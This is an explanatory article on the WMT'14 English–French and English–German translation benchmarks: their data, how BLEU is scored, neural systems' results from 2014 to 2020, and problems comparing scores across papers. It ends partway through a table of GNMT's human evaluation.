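# WMT'14 English–French and English–German as the yardstick of neural translation

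## What are the WMT'14 data, and how does BLEU score a translation?

WMT'14 is the usual name for both the 2014 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation and the texts its organisers released for that year's translation contest. The texts consist of millions of sentences with their translations for training, and about 3,000 news sentences per language pair for testing. Researchers kept reporting neural translation results on two of the pairs, English–French and English–German, for years after the contest, up to and beyond the Transformer, the 2017 design on which today's large language models are based. They reported these results as BLEU scores, which rate a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a human translation. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of the AI company OpenAI used the English–French scores as evidence of how fast AI algorithms improve.

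### The contest

The workshop met in Baltimore in June 2014. In *Findings of the 2014 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation*, Bojar, Buck and colleagues (2014) count 143 entries from 23 institutions in ten translation directions, English into and out of Czech, French, German, Hindi and Russian. All teams received the same training data and then translated the same unseen set of news stories. They could add their own data if they declared it. WMT called a system "constrained" if it had learned only from the provided data, and unconstrained otherwise. WMT explained in its instructions to participants that the organisers were mainly interested in constrained systems, because comparing them shows differences in method rather than in how much text each team owns. Constrained systems could still use taggers, parsers and similar linguistic tools.

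The organisers put online translation services and commercial packages in the unconstrained group by default, because they had no way of knowing how the companies had built them. Some teams worked in both groups. *Stanford University's Submissions to the WMT 2014 Translation Task* (Neidert, Schuster and colleagues, 2014), for example, describes an entry with an optional unconstrained language model.

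The official WMT'14 results came from human rankings, not BLEU. Bojar and colleagues call automatic measures "an imperfect substitute for human assessments". The judges were researchers from the competing teams and trusted colleagues. Each saw a source sentence, a human translation of it (the reference translation) and the outputs of five anonymous systems, and ranked the outputs from best to worst, with ties allowed. Each ranking yields ten pairwise comparisons, and the organisers collected 328,830 comparisons across all translation directions. The neural papers that later made the data famous relied mainly on BLEU, which can be computed without human judges.

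### The training data

A parallel corpus is a collection of sentences in one language paired with their translations in another. WMT'14 offered three for English–German and five for English–French. The sizes below are in sentence pairs and come from Bojar and colleagues. The totals are the sums of those sizes.

| Corpus | Kind of text | English–German | English–French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europarl | European Parliament proceedings | 1,920,209 | 2,007,723 |
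| News Commentary | commentary articles | 201,288 | 183,251 |
| Common Crawl | web pages | 2,399,123 | 3,244,152 |
| United Nations | UN documents | none | 12,886,831 |
| 10⁹ corpus | web pages | none | 22,520,400 |
| Total | | 4,520,620 | 40,842,357 |

The French set is nine times the size of the German one, and 87 per cent of it comes from the two corpora that the German set lacks. Chris Callison-Burch collected the larger of these, according to TensorFlow's *giga_fren* page. It is named for its size, about 1.5 billion words across both languages. The test consists of news, unlike most of the training text. News Commentary is probably the closest match in style, and it supplies 4 per cent of the German pairs and less than half a per cent of the French.

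The organisers also released news text in single languages, including 30 million French sentences and 90 million German ones, for the phrase-based systems that dominated the field at the time. These systems build translations from phrase pairs found in a parallel corpus and use a language model, trained only on text in the target language, to favour fluent combinations. Early neural translators mostly didn't use the single-language text. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, point out that the phrase-based system they compared against had a further 418 million words of such text. Two constrained systems could therefore have learned from quite different amounts of text.

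Papers on English–German agree on 4.5 million sentence pairs. For English–French, the usual figures are 36 million and 12 million, and 40.8 million hardly ever appears.

The first of these is poorly documented. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Recurrent Models with Fast-Forward Connections for Neural Machine Translation*, list all five corpora and call the result the full corpus, but they put it at 36 million pairs without explaining the missing 4.8 million. Those pairs were probably removed in cleaning. WMT distributed the text raw, with sentences of any length and even empty ones, and researchers commonly drop empty lines, very long sentences and pairs whose two sides differ too much in length. *Translationese as a Language in "Multilingual" NMT* (2019) supports this explanation, since it uses the WMT'15 English–French data without any filter and reports 41 million pairs.

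The 12 million pairs come from a selection described in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014). Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues considered the two crawled corpora "quite noisy" and saw little point in training on everything, which produces huge models that aren't necessarily better. They used a standard data selection method, which scores every sentence pair with language models trained on text from the desired domain and with models trained on the general pool, then keeps the pairs that are much more probable under the domain models. Their sample of the desired domain was the WMT news tests of 2012 and 2013. The selection kept 348 million of the 850 million French words.

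The 850 million words were themselves a reduced set. The corpora that Cho and colleagues list add up to about 1.36 billion French words, 780 million of them from the 10⁹ corpus. Bahdanau and colleagues give that corpus only 272.5 million words, which brings the total to exactly 850 million. Someone had evidently cut the 10⁹ corpus to about a third of its size before the main selection began. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, trained on the same selection and gave its size as 12 million sentences.

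So a model trained on the subset has seen less than a third of the available pairs, but they are the ones that most resemble earlier editions of the test. It is hard to say in advance whether that helps or hurts. Zhou and colleagues sensibly keep the two conditions in separate blocks of their results table.

### The test set

The test set, newstest2014, has 3,003 sentences each for English–French and English–German. The organisers took whole stories from news sites. The English ones come from outlets such as the BBC, CNN and News.com Australia, and the German ones come largely from regional papers like the *Schwarzwälder Bote*. In each set, about 1,500 sentences were originally written in English and about 1,500 in French or German. The translation agency Capita and the Russian search company Yandex translated all of them directly, without going through a third language. Each sentence has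 one reference translation.

Up to 2013, the organisers took about 500 sentences from each of six languages and translated them into the other five. This produced one test set that covered every combination of languages, including ones outside the contest, such as Czech–Russian. But about two thirds of the sentences in an English–French test were originally written in neither English nor French. A system might be given an English translation of a Czech sentence, and its output would be compared with a French translation of the same Czech sentence. Bojar and colleagues mention doubts about whether this was a good test of French–English translation, and the 2014 design removes the third language.

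When a system translates newstest2014 from English into French, half of its input is original English, and the other half is English that a translator made from French. For that second half, the reference translation is the French original. Translated text has its own traits, known as translationese, so the two halves may not be equally hard. The test files record the original language of each story, so anyone can score the halves separately.

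### How BLEU works

Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM introduced BLEU in 2002 because human evaluation was slow and expensive. *TensorBLEU* (Filipek, 2025) restates the metric compactly. BLEU compares a system's output with the reference and ignores the source sentence. It works on n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. For each *n* from 1 to 4, the precision $p_n$ is the fraction of n-grams in the output that also occur in the reference.

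The count needs a safeguard. Without one, the output "the the the the the the" would have a perfect $p_1$ against any reference that contains "the". BLEU therefore clips the counts: an n-gram earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. If the reference is "the cat is on the mat", the six repetitions earn credit for two, and $p_1$ is 2/6. In general,

$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{g} \min\big(\text{count of } g \text{ in the output},\ \text{count of } g \text{ in the reference}\big)}{\sum_{g} \text{count of } g \text{ in the output}}$$

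where *g* runs over the distinct n-grams of the output. For a test set of many sentences, one clips within each sentence and then adds up the numerators and the denominators over the whole set before dividing.

Precision has a second loophole, because a system could output only the few words it is sure of. The brevity penalty BP closes it. Let *c* be the total length of the output and *r* the total length of the reference. Then

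$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \cdot \text{BP} \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

The fourth root of the product is the geometric mean of the four precisions.

Suppose a system outputs "the cat sat on the mat" and the reference is "the cat is on the mat". Both have six words, so there is no brevity penalty.

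| *n* | n-grams in the output | Matches | $p_n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the, cat, sat, on, the, mat | the, cat, on, the, mat | 5/6 |
| 2 | the cat, cat sat, sat on, on the, the mat | the cat, on the, the mat | 3/5 |
| 3 | the cat sat, cat sat on, sat on the, on the mat | on the mat | 1/4 |
| 4 | the cat sat on, cat sat on the, sat on the mat | none | 0/3 |

The wrong word is in all three of the four-word sequences, so none of them match. That one zero makes the whole product zero, and the sentence scores 0, as gibberish would. Single-sentence scores like this are close to useless without smoothing, such as adding a small constant to the counts. Filipek includes smoothing options in a tool that scores individual sentences during training.

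Pooling the counts over a test set avoids the problem. If we add a second sentence of seven words that the system gets exactly right, its counts are 7/7, 6/6, 5/5 and 4/4, and the pooled precisions become 12/13, 9/11, 6/9 and 4/7. The two sentences together score 73.2, whereas the average of their separate scores is 50.

A realistic test has thousands of sentences and lower precisions. With precisions of 0.65, 0.42, 0.29 and 0.20 and no brevity penalty, the product is 0.0158 and its fourth root is 0.355, so BLEU is about 35.5. If the output were 5 per cent shorter than the reference, the penalty would be 0.949 and the score 33.7. The geometric mean also gives rare long matches more weight than common short ones. Raising $p_4$ from 0.20 to 0.22 adds almost 0.9 points, while raising $p_1$ by the same amount adds less than 0.3.

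The documentation for the translation toolkit fairseq, in a copy hosted by DagsHub, shows the scorer's printout for a neural model on the 3,003 English–French sentences. The precisions for sequences of one to four words are 67.5, 46.9, 34.4 and 25.5 per cent, the output is slightly longer than the reference, and the score is 40.83. An output of 83,262 words contains some 74,000 four-word sequences, so about 19,000 of them matched and the score could not be zero. The printout gives the reference length as 82,787 words, whereas Bojar and colleagues count 81,194 French words in the test set. The two counts presumably use different tokenisation, that is, different rules for splitting text into units, and any such difference also affects the BLEU score.

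### Why researchers settled on these two pairs

Anyone could download the training text, the test set, the human judgments and the contestants' submitted translations for free. A group with a new model could train on the same sentences as its rivals and calculate its own score for the contest's best system.

The two pairs also complement each other, because an idea that works on both is less likely to be a trick that suits one of them. English–French had a very large corpus for 2014 and joins two fairly similar languages, while English–German had a medium-sized corpus and is a harder pair. German compounds and inflections produce many more distinct words. The German side of Common Crawl has 1.64 million distinct words in 55 million words of text, while the French side has 0.89 million in 91 million. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues gave their model an output vocabulary of 160,000 words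 for German and 80,000 for French.

WMT then stopped treating French as a central language. Its *translation task* announcement for 2015 named Czech and German, each paired with English, as the core languages for the next three years. That may be part of why researchers working on English–French kept using the 2014 test instead of moving to a newer one each year.

English–French also had a ready-made baseline. In a talk in September 2014, Holger Schwenk of the University of Le Mans, one of Cho's co-authors, complained that papers on neural translation were hard to compare fairly because so many of their tricks went undocumented. As a remedy, *Deep Learning for MT* (Schwenk, 2014) offered a complete English–French phrase-based system, trained on WMT'14 data with the open-source toolkit Moses. The package included the preselected training text and a public table where anyone could enter results.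 The baseline that Cho and colleagues built with Moses scored 33.30 BLEU on newstest2014, which became the score for neural systems to beat.

The public data also included 1,000-best lists, which hold the phrase-based system's thousand highest-scoring candidate translations for each sentence. A neural network could re-rank these candidates instead of producing its own translation, and any gain over the phrase-based system's 33.30 was due to the network. Sutskever and colleagues say they chose this task and this subset because these lists and the tokenised training and test sets were public. They estimate that picking the best candidate for every sentence would have scored about 45.

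## What did neural systems score on WMT'14, from 2014 to today?

In 2014 the best purely neural translator scored 34.81 BLEU on English–French, compared with 33.30 for the phrase-based baseline and 37.0 for the contest's best entry. Single models passed 41 in 2017, and a model trained with extra text reached 46.4 in 2020. English–German scores rose from about 21 in 2015 to 35.0 in 2018. These gains came partly from new network designs and partly from training techniques, ways of handling rare words, averaging several models and additional text.

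### seq2seq

A recurrent network reads text one word at a time and updates a set of numbers, its state, after each word. Seq2seq, the model of Sutskever and colleagues, joins two LSTMs, a type of recurrent network that retains information over long stretches. The first LSTM reads the English sentence and passes its final state of 8,000 numbers to the second, which receives no other information about the sentence. The second LSTM writes the French translation word by word, computing a probability for every word in its vocabulary at each step. Each LSTM has four layers of 1,000 cells, because each added layer reduced the model's uncertainty about the next word by nearly 10 per cent.

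The model reads the English sentence backwards. Suppose the sentence *a b c* translates word for word as *α β γ*. In normal order, the network processes *a b c α β γ*, and every word is three steps from its translation. With the source reversed, it processes *c b a α β γ*, and the distances are one, three and five steps. The average is unchanged, but the first translated words are now closer to the words they translate. Sutskever and colleagues believe this makes it easier for training to get started, though they say they have no complete explanation. A single model scored 26.17 with the source in normal order and 30.59 with it reversed.

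The network had a vocabulary of 160,000 English words and 80,000 French ones and replaced all others with an "unknown" symbol. In one test sentence, Ulrich Hackenberg of the carmaker Audi came out as "Ulrich UNK", which BLEU counts as an error. Even with this limited vocabulary, only 64 million of the model's 384 million parameters belonged to the recurrent connections, and the rest were essentially tables of words. Four of the eight graphics processors (GPUs) used in training were devoted to computing the probabilities of output words. Training took about ten days.

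No single seq2seq model beat the phrase-based baseline. The 34.81 came from an ensemble of five separately trained models whose predictions were averaged. It also depended on beam search, which keeps several promising partial translations instead of committing to the most likely word at each step. With one candidate instead of twelve, the ensemble scored 33.00.

The paper's highest score, 36.5, came from using the ensemble to rescore the candidates in the baseline's 1,000-best lists. The two systems' scores were averaged equally, and the candidate with the highest average was chosen. Reversal made little difference to rescoring, with a single forward model reaching 35.61 and a single reversed one 35.85. The forward model was evidently much better at ranking translations than at producing them.

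### Attention

Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that a fixed-size state was a bottleneck for long sentences. Their alternative keeps one vector, or list of numbers, for each source word. Two recurrent networks produce these vectors, one reading forwards and one backwards, so that each vector $h_j$ describes source word *j* together with its surroundings. Before writing output word *i*, the decoder (the network that writes the translation) looks back over all of them. A small network compares the decoder's current state with each $h_j$ and gives it a relevance score $e_{ij}$. The scores become weights that add up to one, and the decoder receives the weighted average $c_i$:

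$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})}, \qquad c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, h_j$$

In this mechanism, called attention, the model learns the weights along with its other parameters, without being given the word correspondences. When it translated "European Economic Area" into French, it put the most weight first on "Area" to produce *zone*, then on "Economic", and then on "European".

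The experiment compared this design with a fixed-state model on the same data, training each once on sentences of up to 30 words and once on sentences of up to 50. With the 30-word limit, the fixed-state model scored 13.93 on newstest2014 and the attention model 21.50. With the 50-word limit, they scored 17.82 and 26.75. The fixed-state scores fell steeply as sentences got longer, while the attention model trained on the longer sentences showed no decline even at 50 words or more. In one long sentence about a doctor's right to admit patients, the attention model correctly translated "based on his status as a health care worker", while the fixed-state model's translation ended with "based on his state of health".

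Longer training, 252 hours on one GPU, raised the score to 28.45, the figure that Sutskever and colleagues list. Their own single model scored 30.59, but the comparison is uneven because the attention model had a vocabulary of 30,000 words and an eighth as many GPUs. Bahdanau and colleagues therefore also scored only the sentences without unknown words, and barred the models from producing the unknown symbol. The attention model then scored 36.15 and the phrase-based system 35.63. These were gains of 7.7 and 2.3 points, so vocabulary was clearly a large part of the remaining gap.

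### GNMT and ConvS2S

By 2016 neural systems had passed the best 2014 entry. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) lists an ensemble of six-layer LSTMs at 37.5, and the deep recurrent model of Zhou and colleagues at 39.2 alone and 40.4 as an ensemble. Both relied on a separate step to replace unknown words after translation.

Google's system, GNMT, removed most of that problem by building words from subword units. With a vocabulary of 32,000 pieces, the model can write words it has never stored whole, such as "feud" from "fe" and "ud". Compared with a word-based version, this raised the English–French score from 37.90 to 38.95 and the English–German score from 23.12 to 24.61, German having many compounds. GNMT was also deeper, with eight LSTM layers in both the encoder and the decoder. In Google's experience, plain stacks worked well up to four layers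 and very poorly beyond eight, so the designers added residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

After ordinary training, a refinement stage used reinforcement learning to push the model towards outputs with high sentence-level scores. This raised English–French to 39.92, although human judges saw no improvement, and left English–German at 24.6. Basic English–French training took six days on 96 GPUs, and refinement took about three more. These scores are averages over eight models, which is more cautious than reporting one run. An ensemble of eight models reached 41.16 on English–French and 26.30 on English–German.

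Recurrent networks are slow to train because each step depends on the one before. *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning* (Gehring, Auli and colleagues, 2017) replaced them with convolutions, which compute each position from a small window of neighbouring words, so all positions can be computed at once during training. Stacking layers widens the window, so that six layers with windows of five words cover 25 words. The paper's model, ConvS2S, has 15 layers in both the encoder and the decoder, with a separate attention step in every decoder layer.

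ConvS2S scored 40.46 on English–French and 25.16 on English–German, in the figures that later papers usually cite. Another version of the paper gives 40.51 for French. The French model trained for about 37 days on eight GPUs, half the GPU time of GNMT's basic model. ConvS2S also translated the development set in about a ninth of the time GNMT took, on a comparable but weaker GPU.

### The Transformer

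Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, dropped both recurrence and convolution. In their Transformer, attention connects the words of a sentence with one another as well as the output with the source. Each word supplies three vectors, a query, a key and a value. The model compares a word's query with every word's key, turns the results into weights and takes the weighted average of the values. For all words at once,

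$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where the rows of *Q*, *K* and *V* are the queries, keys and values, softmax is the same conversion into weights as in Bahdanau's formula, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. Dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing so large that training stalls. Several such comparisons, or heads, run side by side in each layer. Any two words are one step apart, however long the sentence. Since nothing in this calculation depends on word order, the model adds a code for each word's position to its input.

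The smaller "base" version trained for 12 hours on eight GPUs and scored 38.1 on English–French and 27.3 on English–German. The "big" version took three and a half days and scored 41.8 and 28.4. The German results were more impressive, since even the base model beat every earlier ensemble and the big model beat the best of them by two points. On French, the base model scored below GNMT and ConvS2S, and the big model beat the best earlier ensemble by only half a point.

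That half-point lead is uncertain because the paper gives 41.8 for French in its abstract and results table but 41.0 in the text of its results section. The lower figure is probably left over from an earlier version, and some later papers still cite it. At 41.0, the big Transformer would still be the best single model of its time, but it would score below the GNMT and ConvS2S ensembles. Either way, its training took about a tenth of the GPU time of ConvS2S, on somewhat faster chips.

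### A recurrent model with the Transformer's training techniques

The Transformer came with a set of training techniques that an older design could also use. Chen, Firat and colleagues (2018), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, tested how much of the gain belonged to them. They started from GNMT, made all the encoder (source-reading) layers read in both directions, and added four techniques:

- attention with several heads
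- layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range
- label smoothing, which discourages the model from being too certain of any one word
- synchronous training, in which all GPUs finish a batch before the model changes

They called the result RNMT+ and ran it against ConvS2S and the Transformer on the same prepared data, with the same scoring.

RNMT+ averaged 41.00 on English–French and 28.49 on English–German, while the big Transformer averaged 40.73 and 27.94 in the same setup. Careless training of the Transformer is unlikely to explain the gap, since six of the Transformer paper's eight authors were among Chen's co-authors. The Transformer's scores are lower than its published ones mainly because Chen and colleagues averaged over many evaluations and skipped some customary processing of the output, which alone accounts for about 0.6 points.

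The margins are small, and RNMT+ took roughly twice the GPU time, using 32 GPUs against the Transformer's 16 for a similar number of days. Still, the experiment shows that a recurrent network could match the Transformer's quality. Removing recurrence therefore can't explain most of the Transformer's gain over GNMT on this test. When Chen and colleagues removed techniques from RNMT+, it lost 1.3 points on French without synchronous training, 0.7 without label smoothing and 0.6 without multiple heads. Neither model trained stably without layer normalisation.

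They also combined the two designs. A Transformer encoder with a recurrent decoder scored 41.12 on French, compared with 39.92 for a recurrent encoder with a Transformer decoder. Encoders that contained both kinds of layer did best, scoring up to 41.67 on French and 28.84 on German.

### Faster training, more text and more layers

In *Scaling Neural Machine Translation*, Ott, Edunov and colleagues (2018) kept the big Transformer's design but changed how it was trained. They used 16-bit instead of 32-bit arithmetic for most calculations, batches of about 400,000 tokens instead of 25,000, and 128 GPUs. The model scored 29.3 on English–German after 85 minutes of training and 43.2 on English–French after eight and a half hours. Adding 140 million sentence pairs from the web raised the English–German score to 29.8, but a similar addition lowered the English–French score to 42.1.

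The time needed to reach a fixed score also became a standard hardware test. MLPerf, an industry benchmark for machine-learning computers, set a target BLEU score for English–German on newstest2014 and measured how long each machine took to train a model that reached it. Exceeding the target did not improve a machine's result.

The largest later gains came from text in the target language alone, which back-translation turns into training pairs. For English–German, a model trained to translate German into English first translates German news. The English–German model then trains on pairs with this machine-translated English as the source and the original, human-written German as the target. In *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* (2018), Edunov, Ott and colleagues used 226 million German sentences and 31 million French ones this way, and reached 35.0 on English–German and 45.6 on English–French.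 DeepL, a commercial translator trained on its own high-quality data, had reported 33.3 and 45.9.

Oddly, less accurate back-translations worked better. With 24 million added pairs, the German score rose from 30.88 to 32.33 when the reverse model chose its most probable translations. It rose to 34.46 when the model picked words at random according to their probabilities, even though this produced errors such as a "Mr President" that was not in the German. The most probable translations are very regular, so a model learns little from them. In a smaller experiment on an earlier news test, back-translated news helped almost as much as genuine parallel text from the usual mixed sources, so some of the gain on newstest2014 probably also came from familiarity with news.

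In *Very Deep Transformers for Neural Machine Translation*, Liu, Duh and colleagues (2020) trained a Transformer with 60 encoder and 12 decoder layers, where the original had six of each. Training normally fails at this depth, which they prevented by measuring how much each layer's output varied at the start of training and rescaling the connections to match. Without extra text, the model scored 43.8 BLEU on English–French and 30.1 on English–German. A wider version with 36 encoder layers and back-translation reached 46.4 on English–French.

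Their six-layer comparison model has the same basic dimensions as the 2017 base Transformer, yet it scored 41.3 on French instead of 38.1, most likely because it was trained for longer. That 3.2-point difference is larger than the 2.5 points that the extra layers added.

The table collects the main results. Dashes mark scores that the papers do not report.

| System | Single or ensemble | English–French | English–German |
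|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based baseline, 2014 | not neural | 33.30 | – |
| Best contest entry, 2014 | not neural | 37.0 | – |
| seq2seq, normal order, 2014 | single | 26.17 | – |
| seq2seq, reversed, 2014 | single | 30.59 | – |
| seq2seq, reversed, 2014 | ensemble of 5 | 34.81 | – |
| Baseline rescored by seq2seq, 2014 | ensemble of 5, hybrid | 36.5 | – |
| Bahdanau attention, 2014 | single | 28.45 | – |
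| GNMT, 2016 | single | 39.92 | 24.6 |
| GNMT, 2016 | ensemble of 8 | 41.16 | 26.30 |
| ConvS2S, 2017 | single | 40.46 | 25.16 |
| ConvS2S, 2017 | ensemble | 41.29 | 26.36 |
| Transformer base, 2017 | single | 38.1 | 27.3 |
| Transformer big, 2017 | single | 41.8 | 28.4 |
| RNMT+, 2018 | single | 41.00 | 28.49 |
| Transformer big, Ott and colleagues, 2018 | single | 43.2 | 29.3 |
| Transformer big with back-translation, 2018 | single | 45.6 | 35.0 |
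| 60-layer encoder, Liu and colleagues, 2020 | single | 43.8 | 30.1 |
| 36-layer encoder with back-translation, 2020 | single | 46.4 | – |

The highest scores listed are 46.4 for French and 35.0 for German, and systems since 2020 may have scored higher. Among single models without extra text, English–French rose by more than nine points between 2014 and 2016 and by about four in the next four years. The early jump came partly from more training data, since seq2seq was trained on the 12-million-pair selection and GNMT on 36 million pairs. All scores are as published, and the papers did not all compute BLEU in the same way.

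### What researchers use the test for now

Researchers still use WMT'14 as a convenient task for new methods of generating text. *Next-Concept Modeling* (October 2026) introduces a method that drafts text coarsely and fills in the detail in parallel. Its examples include WMT'14 translations from German into English, the reverse of the usual direction, alongside news summaries, short stories and a Sudoku puzzle. In one translation, the model writes that Thailand "has just come out of" a technical recession where the reference has "narrowly emerged from". The sentence reads well and is close in meaning, but it scores only 30.6.

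According to the thesis *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026), the old results also make it possible to trace progress over many years, because virtually all translation papers used BLEU as their main measure until recently.

Researchers use newer tests for large language models. *Scaling Model and Data for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) compares systems on WMT24++, which extends WMT's 2024 test to many more languages, and reports learned quality measures. One of these, COMETKiwi, estimates quality without a reference translation. From English into Arabic, Google Translate scores 88.9 on it, Gemini 3 Pro 88.6, an open model with 12 billion parameters 88.4, and GPT-5 88.2. These scores cannot be converted into BLEU on newstest2014. A language model's score on the 2014 test would be hard to interpret anyway, because the sentences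 and their translations have been online for twelve years and may well be in its training text.

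## Can the scores be compared, and do they track translation quality?

WMT'14 scores from different papers can differ by one or two BLEU points even when the translations are equally good, because researchers prepared the text and ran the scorer differently. A lead of half a point, like the big Transformer's over earlier ensembles on French, is therefore weak evidence of better translation. Larger gaps are more trustworthy, but when scores are close, human judges sometimes rank the systems differently than BLEU does.

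### How scoring choices change BLEU

BLEU counts shared word sequences, so the score depends on what counts as a word. Suppose a system writes "the rich-text editor" and the reference has "a rich-text editor". If "rich-text" is one word, two of the three words and one of the two word pairs match. If the scorer splits it into "rich" and "text", three of the four words and two of the three pairs match. Splitting the word therefore raises both precisions, the fractions of words and pairs that match, even though the translation is the same.

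In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) measured the effect on real data. He scored one online translator's output for the 2017 contest under several processing schemes, applying each scheme to both the output and the reference.

| Processing | English–German | German–English |
|---|---|---|
| Common tokeniser, run by the researcher | 25.8 | 31.2 |
| The same, with compounds split | 26.1 | 31.7 |
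| The same tokeniser, with rare words replaced by an "unknown" symbol | 26.5 | 31.4 |
| WMT's official scoring script | 26.6 | 33.0 |
| WMT's official script, ignoring capital letters | 27.2 | 34.2 |

Excluding the rare-word row and capitalization, the choice of processing changed the score by up to 1.8 points, and by about one point on average over twelve translation directions. Early neural systems had limited vocabularies, so researchers had to replace rare words in the training text with an unknown symbol, and could easily do the same to the reference by mistake. The unknown symbols in the output and the reference then match and earn credit, which raised the English–Finnish score from 22.2 to 25.4. Post started looking into the problem partly because his own software had altered the reference and shifted his scores by half a point.

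No fixed correction can convert one kind of score into another, because the official script gives higher scores than those computed with the common tokeniser for German, but lower ones for Russian and Czech.

Post also tried to work out which settings some influential papers had used, but he could not fully determine them for Bahdanau and colleagues' attention paper, GNMT or the Transformer. The GNMT and Transformer researchers had evidently tokenised the reference themselves, but it was unclear whether they had ignored capital letters. That choice changes the English–German score by about half a point.

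### Why the phrase-based comparison holds

The 2014 English–French results show that the same translations can get different BLEU scores from different scoring methods, and that scoring the systems with the same script avoids this problem. The contest's results site lists the best entry at 35.8 BLEU. Sutskever and colleagues downloaded that entry's translations, scored them with the script they used for seq2seq, which works on tokenised text, and got 37.0.

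The best result in "Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks", 36.5 BLEU, is half a point below the best contest entry when both are scored with the same script. Compared with that entry's official score of 35.8, it would appear to be 0.7 points ahead.

The comparison with the phrase-based baseline does not have this flaw. The script reproduces the baseline's published score of 33.30, so that score and the ensemble's 34.81 are on the same scale. The same is true of the scores in any paper that runs its competitors' translations through the same script as its own.

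### Two German test sets and several training sets

For English–German, newstest2014 also exists in two versions. The organisers found problems in the data during the evaluation and removed about a tenth of it, which left 2,737 sentences. They later corrected the problems and released a full version, which has 3,004 sentences according to Post and 3,003 according to Bojar and colleagues. Many researchers didn't know there were two versions and never said which they had used. The choice of version probably has a modest effect on scores. If the removed tenth scored five points below the rest, including it would lower the overall score by roughly half a point.

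The training data also vary. "WMT'14" in a results table often refers only to the test set, newstest2014. Ott and colleagues, for example, trained their English–German model on the 2016 release. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019), which describes a hardware benchmark, lists WMT'16 data for the GNMT task and WMT'17 data for the Transformer task. It sets the GNMT target at 21.8 in sacreBLEU and the Transformer target at 25.0 in plain BLEU, so the two targets are not directly comparable.

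Small differences in how the same training text is prepared can affect scores more than which year's data is used. Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, trained English–German models on WMT'20 data, changing only the maximum sentence length. The model scored 30.9 with a limit of 120 subword units and 26.6 with a limit of 60. Papers seldom describe this step because it is routine. The effect may be smaller on newstest2014, but the unexplained difference between 36 and 40.8 million English–French pairs could also affect scores.

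### sacreBLEU and the habit of copying scores

Post's remedy was sacreBLEU, a program that takes untokenised translations from the researcher and downloads the reference itself. It applies WMT's official tokenisation and prints the score with a short code that records the test set, the treatment of capital letters, the tokenisation and the program version. The setting "wmt14" selects the 2,737 German sentences, and "wmt14/full" selects the restored set. Since the researcher never touches the reference, most of the accidents described above can't happen.

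Researchers were slow to adopt sacreBLEU. Marie and colleagues read 769 translation papers from 2010 to 2020 and recorded how each compared its systems. Before 2015, authors rarely copied scores from earlier papers into their own tables. In 2019 and 2020 nearly 40 per cent did, often without sacreBLEU. Some compared a sacreBLEU score with a score from another tool, although sacreBLEU makes scores comparable only when it computes both. In the same two years, 38.5 per cent of papers declared a method superior after comparing systems that had used different data.

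Copying another system's score also rules out a significance test, because the test needs that system's translations. The usual test, the paired bootstrap, draws many artificial test sets by picking sentences at random from the real one, with repeats, and counts how often each system scores higher. This shows whether a lead depends on a few favourable sentences. The share of papers that ran a test of this kind peaked at 65 per cent in 2011 and fell sharply after 2016.

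Even a large difference in scores needs a significance test. Marie and colleagues took a Japanese–English system that scored 25.5 and replaced one sentence of its output with a single token repeated 10,000 times. The score dropped to 18.7, but the bootstrap found no significant difference between the two versions. This is because more than a third of the resampled test sets leave that sentence out, and on those the two versions are identical.

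Of the papers from 2019 and 2020, 17.4 per cent had all five faults: they relied on BLEU alone, ran no significance test, copied scores, didn't use sacreBLEU and compared systems with different data. The order of WMT'14 systems within about a point of each other is therefore mostly unknown. On English–French, the ConvS2S ensemble at 41.29 and the GNMT ensemble at 41.16 are best treated as tied. The rise from the low thirties to above 40 is far too large for differences in tokenisation to explain.

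### What human judges thought in 2014

Even a perfectly computed BLEU score measures only overlap with one translation. The contest's human rankings offer a first check.

On English–German, the judges put Edinburgh's syntax-based system and an online service in the top group. A purely rule-based system from the company PROMT, using hand-written grammar and dictionaries, was in the second. Two other rule-based systems tied with Edinburgh's phrase-based entry in the fourth. These groups are somewhat tentative because Bojar and colleagues used a 90 per cent confidence level for this pair, after the usual 95 per cent left nine of the 18 systems in one tie.

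The official ranking table lists no BLEU scores, but BLEU is likely to underrate rule-based systems. A statistical system learns the wording that human translators commonly choose, and its developers usually tune it to raise BLEU. A rule-based system may express the same meaning in words that the reference doesn't contain. On English–French, the two rule-based systems that had tied with Edinburgh came near the bottom, so the judges did not favor rule-based output in general. German word order and inflection probably explain why the phrase-based system did no better than those two when translating into German.

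Later papers cite Edinburgh's phrase-based system, at 37.0 BLEU, as the best English–French entry at WMT'14, but the human judges placed it in a five-way tie for second, behind an online service.

Human rankings are noisy too. Bojar and colleagues measured agreement between judges on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.43 for English–German, the highest of the ten directions, and 0.30 for English–French, the lowest. When judges saw the same English–French comparison twice, their agreement with themselves was only 0.51.

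### GNMT's human evaluation

Google ran a more direct test in 2016. People fluent in both languages rated translations of 500 English–French sentences from newstest2014 on a scale from 0 (complete nonsense) to 6 (perfect). They saw four translations of each sentence side by side.

| Translation | BLEU | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Best phrase-based contest entry | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| GNMT ensemble before reinforcement learning | 40.35 | 4.46 |
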